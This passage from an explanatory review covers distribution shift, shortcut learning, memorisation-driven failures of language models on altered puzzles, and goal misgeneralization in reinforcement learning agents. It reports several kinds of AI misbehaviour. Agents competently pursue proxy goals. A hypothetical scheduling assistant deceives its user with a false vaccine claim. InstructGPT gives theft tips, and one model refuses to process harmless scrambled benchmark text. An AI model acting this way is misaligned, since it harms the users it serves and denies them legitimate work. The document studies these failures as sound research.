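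A small example shows that preferring simple rules need not close this gap. Suppose each input is two bits, and training contains only 00, labeled 0, and 11, labeled 1. The inputs 01 and 10 can be labeled in four ways, and each corresponds to a short rule: copy the first bit, copy the second bit, answer 1 if both bits are 1, or answer 1 if either is. The two copying rules are equally short and disagree on both unseen inputs. If one of them is the true rule and deployment consists of 01 and 10, a learner that picks the other is always wrong. More training data doesn't help, because the training distribution never produces those inputs, whereas Wolpert's learner sees more of the inputs as its data grow.

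So one part of the no-free-lunch argument still holds despite the objection to the uniform average. A guarantee about deployment needs an assumption about how deployment relates to training, as the swapped "cat" and "dog" labels also showed. It is not enough to assume that the world is simple. One would also have to assume that the same simple rule holds in training and deployment, and that the training data suffice to identify it.

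### What an agent would need to know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that copes with a wide range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This result gives a necessary condition for coping with shifts, rather than assumptions that would justify trust in an agent.

A causal model here is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It is causal because it also predicts the results of interventions. If someone forces a variable to take a certain value, that variable's usual probabilities no longer apply, but every other variable's probabilities given its direct causes stay the same.

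The shifts in the theorem are *local interventions*. Each one changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing it, moving it by a constant or swapping yes and no. Mixtures also count, so that one intervention happens with some probability and another happens otherwise. An agent in this setting makes a single decision, possibly after observing some variables, and a known utility function scores the result. Three conditions matter most:

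- The agent receives a description of the shift. This is easier than coping with an unannounced shift, so whatever knowledge the easy task requires, the hard one requires too.
- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. A diagnosis or a weather forecast usually fits this description. Most reinforcement learning does not, because there actions change later states.
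- No single policy is best under every distribution. Otherwise the agent could cope with every shift without knowing anything.

If the agent is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent never observes. This theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely balanced parameter values, as when a variable changes only the spread of some quantity and the expected utility depends only on that quantity's average.

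### Reading the model from the agent's decisions

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model, which Richens and Everitt illustrate with the example of a doctor. Patients may have either of two diseases, X and Y. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments can remove them. The doctor decides whether to prescribe a painkiller and sees only how well patients do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that once X is cured the painkiller is worth 0.4 to a patient who has Y and −0.2 to one who doesn't, because of its side effects. Prescribing nothing is worth 0. An observer wants to find f, the fraction of patients who have Y after everyone has been cured of X. Prescribing the painkiller is worth 0.4f − 0.2(1 − f) = 0.6f − 0.2 on average. If both diseases are cured, it is worth −0.2.

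Now let a share r of the patients receive only the cure for X, and let the rest receive both cures. The doctor knows r but not which treatment a given patient had. Prescribing is worth

r(0.6f − 0.2) + (1 − r)(−0.2) = 0.6fr − 0.2

which is zero at r = 1/(3f). An optimal doctor withholds the drug when r is below this value and prescribes it when r is above. If the observer raises r step by step and the doctor switches at r = 2/3, then f = 0.5. (A doctor who prescribes for no value of r must think f is below 1/3. The observer would then mix in patients who certainly have Y.)

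The observer repeats the procedure with X present in everyone instead of cured. If the fraction with Y is 0.8 instead of 0.5, X makes Y more likely. To test whether Y affects X, the observer fixes Y and checks whether X changes. In larger networks, the observer starts with the direct causes of utility and works back to more remote ones, holding the other variables fixed.

The second theorem allows for agents that make mistakes. Let δ be the agent's maximum regret across the shifts. With δ = 0.02, the doctor may switch at any r from 0.60 to about 0.73, because either choice adds little regret near the switching point. The observer's estimate of f then lies between about 0.45 and 0.56. For small δ, the error grows roughly in proportion to δ. When δ reaches 0.1, a doctor who never prescribes is within the bound for every value of r and so has no switching point. The procedure also can't detect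 causal links that are weak compared with δ, but it never adds a link that isn't there.

Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two yes-or-no variables. Even when the agent's permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two options, the procedure found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the environments had only two variables, this shows little more than that the bounds are not too loose to be useful.

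A third theorem proves the converse, that an agent with an approximate causal model can work out a low-regret policy for any such shift. The theorem also covers any other utility function over the same variables. The proof compares the expected utility of every decision by summing over the possible states of the environment. A machine with limited time may be unable to compute these sums, so a boundedly optimal program needs a causal model for this kind of robustness, but having one may not be enough.

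### Why training data do not settle the causal model

No amount of training data can, in general, supply the causal model that robust agents may need. A joint distribution of x and y can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), so the same data fit a world where x causes y and one where y causes x.

Suppose that 20% of a clinic's patients have a certain illness, and that 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones cough. About 82% of those who cough are then ill, and a system trained on unlimited records learns all these numbers exactly. One day smoke from a fire makes everybody cough, and the system is told about the smoke. If the illness causes the cough, the smoke has not changed who is ill, so "healthy" is the right answer for 80% of patients. If coughing causes the illness, "ill" is now the right answer for 82% of patients. The best answer in each case is wrong for about four out of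 five patients in the other.

A human doctor gets the causal direction right because she knows from other sources that illnesses cause coughs. The system could learn the direction from experiments or from assumptions about the form of the relationship. Unlabelled data from shifted environments can also help, because a change in how common the illness is would change how common coughing is only if the illness causes the cough or the two are linked in some similar way. On the records alone, a program that has the direction right scores the same as one that has it backwards, so a program can be the best for the training distribution and still have it backwards.

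The theorem applies to agents that have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, and there is no evidence that any existing system meets this condition. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less of the causal model. The theorem also leaves out shifts that are hard to describe as interventions, including changes in which cases enter the data, as with the blood test whose healthy controls were all university students. An agent that retrains in each new environment could get some of the causal information there, so the theorem does not imply that it had the whole model beforehand.

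### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, drops the assumption that the agent's decisions don't affect its environment. The world model here is the set of transition probabilities, each the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent is given a goal, which is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

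The assumptions about the environment are strict. It has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent must also act deterministically. Under these conditions the agent's policy determines an estimate of each transition probability P, and the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

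To extract P, the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, an observer offers the agent a bet. The agent will try a in s ten times, returning to s after each attempt, and its first move can commit it to reaching s′ either at most k times or more than k times. If P = 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so an optimal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 2 and on "at most k" from k = 3. The proof's estimate of P is the value of k at which the agent switches, minus one half, divided by the number of attempts, which gives 0.25. With a hundred attempts, the same method gives 0.295.

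Long goals make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but does so on goals of up to 1,001 sub-goals, still determines a transition probability of 0.3 to within about 0.065. For rare transitions, however, the error bound can be larger than the probability itself. With an optimal agent and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the bound for a transition with probability 0.001 is about 0.0045. A very capable agent can therefore be badly wrong about rare transitions, which may become common after a shift.

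An agent that pursues only goals for the next step does not need to know the transition probabilities. To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

The extraction was also tested in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the extracted model still became more accurate with longer training. The average error in a transition probability fell from 0.171, with 500 steps of experience and a goal-depth limit of 10, to 0.031, with 10,000 steps and a limit of 600. However, the agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the method can recover such a model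 but provides no evidence about agents trained without one.

The result bears on whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model. People often cite the "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) against this view, but that theorem would allow a regulator that takes the same action in every state. The 2025 theorem is much stronger, because it ties the model's accuracy to measurable performance. It establishes that the policy contains the information in the model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish that the agent uses this information to plan, and it does not cover environments that the agent sees only in part.

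The theorem's most important assumption for distribution shift is that the transition probabilities never change, so it covers only new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues point out that handling a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge. Suppose each state consists of two variables, x and y, and x causes y within the same time step. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they are almost always equally consistent with y causing x. An agent could therefore achieve every goal in its training environment and still, like the system in the smoke-filled clinic, be unable to tell what will happen to y when something outside that environment changes x.

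## Why do rules that work in training stop working?

A program with little time or memory can use only a few of the regularities in its training environment, and those that help most in training may not hold in deployment. Before anybody trained large networks, psychologists studying human judgement described rules that rely on a few regularities and tried to work out when such rules succeed.

### Cheap rules and the environments they fit

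A *heuristic* is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. A common example is catching a ball. *Homo Heuristicus* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) describes how a player gets to where the ball comes down, without computing the spot, by attending to a single variable, the angle of gaze up to the ball. The player runs so that this angle stays constant. The player's distance from the point below the ball is then proportional to the ball's height, so both reach zero at the same time. Bats, birds and dragonflies intercept prey in a similar way.

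The rule works without an estimate of speed or spin, but only if the object comes down. A player who applied it to a helium balloon would keep backing away as long as the balloon rose.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate as well as save effort. Heuristics are usually explained as saving effort by giving up some accuracy, which Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, call the accuracy–effort trade-off. In Russell and Subramanian's deadline example, which is similar, a poor rule was worth using because it finished early.

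A calculation shows how. Let y = x₁ + 0.3x₂ plus random noise, where the noise and both cues are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One learner estimates both weights by least squares. Another ignores x₂ and estimates only the weight of x₁. After n training cases, their expected squared errors on new cases, beyond the noise that nobody can predict, are

both cues: 2 / (n − 3)

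one cue: 0.09 + 1.09 / (n − 2)

With 10 cases, the two-cue learner's error is 0.29 and the one-cue learner's is 0.23, so the learner that ignores a relevant cue does better. With 100 cases, the errors are 0.02 and 0.10, and the two-cue learner does better. Ignoring x₂ adds 0.09 to the one-cue learner's error at any sample size, and the rest of both errors comes from estimating weights on a small sample. In the terms that Jiao and colleagues use for networks, the one-cue learner has a larger approximation error but a smaller statistical error. Its total error is lower here with up to 14 cases.

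*Take-the-best* applies the same idea to choices between two options, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It checks yes-or-no cues in order of how reliably each has picked the right option and decides on the first cue that differs between the two. *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics*, Collins's review of the book that made these rules well known, describes a contest on 20 datasets between take-the-best and more demanding methods, including multiple regression. Gigerenzer's group has found settings in which a rule this simple predicts more accurately than regression.

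Suppose a city scores 4 points for the first cue, 2 for the second and 1 for the third, and the city with more points is larger. The first cue outweighs the other two together, and the second outweighs the third, so take-the-best makes the same choice as the full sum for every pair of cities. Take-the-best has to learn only the order of the cues, while regression has to estimate three weights, which can easily be wrong when the sample is small.

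Suppose the points change to 4, 3 and 2. The order of the cues is the same, but a city with only the second and third cues now has 5 points and beats a city with only the first. Take-the-best gets that pair wrong. If the cues are independent and each is present in half of the cities, only one pair in 32 is like this, so the rule still does very well. If deployment consisted mostly of such pairs, the rule would be wrong most of the time.

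Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use *ecological rationality* to mean the study of which environments a strategy succeeds or fails in, and why. Collins recounts an experiment in which picking shares by name recognition did well in some environments and worse in another. Researchers built portfolios from companies that people recognised. Portfolios of German shares beat the market indices whether the people were German or American, and so did the portfolio of US shares that Germans recognised. Only the US shares that Americans recognised brought lower returns, perhaps because Americans have heard of so many US companies that recognition tells them little. The researchers noted that this was a single experiment in a rising market.

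### Shortcuts in trained networks

In training, a neural network can learn a *shortcut*, a decision rule that relies on a pattern in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020), the standard treatment of the subject, sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training examples. Shortcuts also work on new examples from the training distribution, so the usual tests don't expose them, and they fail only when the distribution shifts. The paper compares this to an experiment in which rats seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart but were actually smelling the paint.

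Two studies from 2018 did much to establish the problem. Both tested convolutional networks, a design for images. Today's systems are much larger, so the studies' numbers are now of historical interest.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested classifiers on images whose shape and texture conflict. One was a photograph of a cat, altered by style transfer to have the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three guesses was a cat. Humans mostly go by shape. Texture had been a good cue in training because, in ordinary photographs, elephant skin nearly always comes with an elephant.

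Geirhos and Michaelis then trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each picture has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network learned to use shape. The architecture could therefore represent the better rule all along, but the original training distribution did not favor it.

The other study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against roughly 1% at the other two, so the hospital an image came from was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues scored predictions by the chance that a random image with pneumonia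 ranks above a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai images by hospital alone scored 0.861.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Networks could also recognise which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. That alone does not prove that the pneumonia detector used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues selected training images to vary how much more common pneumonia was at one hospital than at the other. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one, the score on the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

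### The best program that reads one cue

Such failures can happen even with perfect training. Suppose a program has to diagnose pneumonia, half the patients are ill, and hardware limits allow the program to compute only one cue per image. One cue is a shortcut, a mark left by a particular hospital's scanner, which matches the diagnosis in 95% of training cases. The other is causal, the shadow that the disease produces on the lung, which the program reads correctly in 90% of cases in any hospital. The best program for the training distribution therefore uses the scanner mark.

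In hospitals where the mark is equally common among ill and healthy patients, the program that relies on the mark scores 50%, while the program that reads the shadow would score 90%. If the mark were more common among healthy patients, the first program could score as low as 5%.

The choice of cue was optimal for the training data, so better optimization cannot remove the failure. More data from the same hospitals would not change the choice, because the chosen cue scores 95 there and the shadow scores 90. A worse optimizer that settled on the shadow would have scored 5 points lower in training and 40 points higher after the move. Networks are also said to prefer simple functions, which can make them more likely to learn a shortcut, but the failure in this example does not depend on that preference.

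A more powerful machine may not help either. Suppose the program can read both cues and the cues' errors are independent. When the cues disagree, the odds that the mark is right are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or about 2 to 1, so the best program always follows the mark. It gives the same answers as the program that reads only the mark, and its accuracy also drops to 50%.

If the program can also read another causal cue that is right 90% of the time and errs independently, the best program now overrules the mark when both causal cues contradict it, because the odds are 81 to 19 in their favour. This program scores 98% in training and 90% after the move. So extra capacity protects a system only if it brings in enough independent evidence to outweigh the shortcut.

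The other remedy is to change the training distribution. If a share s of the training cases came from hospitals where the mark means nothing, a program that follows the mark would be right with probability 0.95(1 − s) + 0.5s. This falls below 0.90 when s exceeds one ninth, so the best one-cue program then uses the shadow. In Stylized-ImageNet, texture is uninformative in every training image, which corresponds to s equal to 1. Giving more weight to groups of examples in which the shortcut fails has a similar effect without new data.

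### Altered versions of familiar problems

A language model's training text contains many famous riddles and exercises with their solutions. A new problem that looks like one of them usually has the same answer, or can at least be solved the same way, so resemblance is a useful cue. Since 2025, several groups have tested how much strong models depend on this cue by changing familiar problems so that the old answer is wrong.

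*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of US school competition problems. Twelve annotators wrote two new versions of each problem, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one in which a small edit makes that method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple versions and 78.5% of the hard ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 92.5%, 91.0% and 78.1%, respectively.

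In one original problem, roughly, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in order, and each speaker after the first must be sitting next to the previous one. The middle person must now speak second, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved this version in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of its failures it treated the new condition as the old one.

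The hard versions also need harder mathematics, which accounts for part of the drop. Huang and colleagues read a small sample of failures, 20 from each of two models, and judged that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Word-for-word recitation was rare. Giving a model the original problem and its solution as a worked example fixed some answers to the hard versions but made others wrong, with a net gain of less than five points for most models.

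Other tests altered easy problems, where difficulty is a less likely explanation for the errors. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) changed one condition in each of 158 text problems and 57 picture problems, mostly at primary-school level, and reported performance losses that often exceeded 60%. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles that they solved almost perfectly in their original form. OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% of the variants right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

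In Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, the edits removed the trick altogether. In the original of one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and no trick is needed. Nine models averaged 84.9% on 30 genuine riddles and 50.7% on their altered twins. A hundred human participants, who each saw six items, did the opposite, with 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. The estimates below are for a typical riddle:

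| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

About 91% of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and measured how closely it could reproduce the rest. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the altered version. This is the study's best evidence that memory of the original caused the errors, since a generally weak model would have done worse on both versions.

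### Do newer models fall less?

Some of the strongest models now lose little accuracy when the form of a problem changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing every word or weaving two problems together letter by letter, and gave the models the decoding rule. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text, and Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters caused the refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro still had trouble with some formats, scoring 99% on text that ran back and forth along rows but 65% on text that ran up and down columns.

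Newer and larger models don't always handle changes of content better. In the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Fascendini and colleagues ran these models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. In the puzzle study, o3, which reasons this way, got twice as many variants right as GPT-4o, so the riddle scores probably understate what the same models can do with more computation. Stronger models have also come out since these tests.

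Models also rely on familiar facts outside puzzles. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on questions about databases whose contents contradict the real world. The models did only slightly worse on direct lookups. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 77.0% with true contents and 58.1% with altered ones. Stronger models followed the tables better but still did worse on the altered databases.

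*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some models keep much of their accuracy even after researchers delete words that the task should require. For three open-weight models, accuracy held up best on items whose answer can often be guessed from the second sentence alone, and only when the deletion left those clues in place. This is more consistent with the models using a shortcut than with their having memorised the test items. Models accessed through a company's API did not show the pattern clearly.

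Scores on these tests can drop for reasons other than shortcuts. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that earlier tests often compared invented material with a different set of real questions, or rewrote passages in ways that changed the reasoning needed. It therefore keeps the task fixed and varies only how familiar the names are. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines a well-known test that changes the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and considers larger numbers as another possible explanation for the reported decline. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes a similar dispute over whether an "accuracy collapse" on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle came from the models or from the design of the experiment. The riddle study is less open to this objection because most of its altered versions are easier than the originals, at least for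 people.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the models behave rationally, because if nearly every riddle in the training text has a trick, looking for the trick is the best policy for that text. They reply that the models still fail to check whether each problem needs one. Both points can be true, as the scanner mark shows, but the objection matters for the remedy because more training on the same text would reinforce the habit. Fascendini and colleagues suggest training on riddles with and without tricks, which might break the habit, though nobody yet knows whether the improvement would extend beyond riddles.

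## When does a system stay competent but pursue the wrong goal?

A shortcut in an image classifier or a puzzle solver produces one wrong answer at a time, but in a system that acts over many steps, it can affect where all the steps lead. Such a system may keep its skills after a distribution shift and use them to bring about something its designers did not want. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, as distinct from a *capability failure*, in which the system no longer does anything competent.

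### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

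"Move right" is a *proxy goal*, a goal that produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues give an example of a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

An agent that ignores the coin still collects it often, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moved and jumped to the right. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a different learning algorithm, and making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's score. In the original experiment, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would have, so the coin may have influenced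 them slightly.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When that share was only 2%, the agents ignored the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

### Why training scores hide the failure

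When the coin is always at the end of the level, running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward throughout training. Something other than reward must therefore determine which policy the agent learns, and, as with other shortcuts, tests on new levels from the same distribution don't expose the difference. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the real goal or gives more frequent feedback.

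*Distinguishing levels* are training levels in which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse than pursuing the intended one. A few of them barely affect the average reward. Suppose that an agent that always runs right gets a randomly placed coin 55% of the time, like the script. If 2% of training levels have random coins, the agent loses 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of the available reward. It would average 9.91 points instead of 10, which would give an engineer little reason to worry.

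The 2% result shows that training can pick up a difference this small, but it isn't guaranteed to. If training may return any policy within 1% of the best average, as in the model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, it could still return the agent that runs to the right. Partly for this reason, they argue for training on regret instead, which they tested in similar grid worlds.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define the intended objective as the reward function R the designers used in training, and the behavioural objective as the reward function R′ the policy appears to optimise. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, after a distribution shift, the policy still acts capably but earns little reward under R because it appears to optimise a different R′.

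To make "appears to optimise" precise, they use a framework that Laurent Orseau and two colleagues published in 2018. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. Either the path comes from an *agent*, which acts to maximise some unknown reward function, or it comes from a *device*, a policy with no assumed goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is a weighted average:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

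p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η(R) and η(d) are the prior probabilities of each reward function and each device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward after the shift and, on average over the paths it takes, p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ). By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate goal is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a grid of 20 × 20 squares. Paths that kept going to the goal's old position after it had moved were millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the alternative. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability that an agent had produced them was only 7%. Because the researchers scripted these paths to fit the two categories, the test shows only that the formula separates clear cases. They did not compute it for CoinRun. They acknowledge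 that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the sums quickly become intractable in complex environments.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without referring to rewards or priors, so their definition covers any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, makes it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, a model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead of the intended one.

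If an agent competently runs right but a small amount of tuning could not get it to fetch coins, Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues' would count it as a capability failure.

Other researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" more loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it to an agent that learned to cross one room containing lava. The agent's policy is a readable decision tree, and the researchers could see from it that the agent had not learned the general task. The agent got stuck when the lava or the goal moved, so this was a capability failure under either definition.

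### Correct reward, wrong goal

Designers can also cause unwanted behaviour by writing the wrong reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this problem from goal misgeneralization by the system's score on the reward as written. Unintended behaviour earns a high score when the reward is wrongly specified, but a low score when the system has misgeneralized its goal.

Shah and colleagues use a program that learns Alice's taste in flights to show how correct feedback can produce a wrong goal. Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. In one training example she chooses a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. By her weights the three flights score −10, −12 and −13. A program with the weights +1, −5 and +2 scores them 9, 1 and 3 and makes the same choice. It also matches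 Alice's choice in the only other training example. In both examples, however, Alice chose the only non-stop flight of the three. If all the flights on offer are non-stop, the program will favour expensive night flights.

It can be hard to tell whether a system learned the wrong goal despite correct feedback or because the feedback was wrong. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative even when that does harm. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. A system can also have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points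 out.

### Mazes, keys and a misleading guide

In a second game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite large.

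In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position. In test mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted, since training didn't show whether colour or shape mattered.

In the third game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and collecting them all was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed on screen as its inventory.

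Shah and colleagues added examples from other settings, including an agent that another team had built to learn from a partner. In a simulated 3D world, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it doesn't know at first. In training, a partner bot often showed the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it past obstacles from one wrong sphere to the next and received repeated penalties. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop.

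DeepMind's language model Gopher showed a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning. Its prompt contained ten sums, each with two unknown variables, and in each example the computer asked for both values before answering. When a new sum had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right values, but when it had none, as in 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Shah and colleagues interpret the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question, which fits all ten examples.

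In two more experiments the agent itself brought about the shift:

- An agent on a grid collected apples, which earned rewards, and shields, which protected it from monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps it often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen levels without monsters and did not make this mistake.
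- An agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. It learned continuously, without a separate test phase. As it became better at chopping, it usually cleared the whole grid, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

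Shah and colleagues say they designed most of their examples to display the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but give little information about how often.

### Why competence makes the failure worse

An agent that breaks down after a shift usually achieves nothing. In the sphere world, an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that skilfully followed the bad guide scored far below zero. Langosco and colleagues make the general point that a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents.

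*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of actions and one that predicts rewards. If the reward model is systematically wrong, better predictions of effects let the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Engineers who improved only the effects model, expecting better generalisation, could therefore make the outcome worse.

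Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that schedules Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic she always met friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant talks her out of it by claiming that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. A less capable assistant would at worst have made a wrong booking. In the actual experiments, the only damage was lost points.

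### Does the word "goal" add anything?

A sceptic could describe every result so far as a policy that generalises badly. On this view, saying the agent "has the goal of moving right" only restates that it moves right, and implies an inner purpose that nobody has found.

Shah and colleagues reply that their definition does not require an inner purpose. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of treating a system as if it had goals because this helps predict its behavior. They concede that thinking in terms of goals does not let anyone predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one. Langosco and colleagues consider the category worth having because the failure has its own causes and dangers.

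If we ascribe a goal to a system because doing so helps predict its behaviour, the goal should also predict behaviour in situations we didn't use to identify it. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a CoinRun agent that might have been either moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable to distinguish the two goals. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, as expected if that was its goal.

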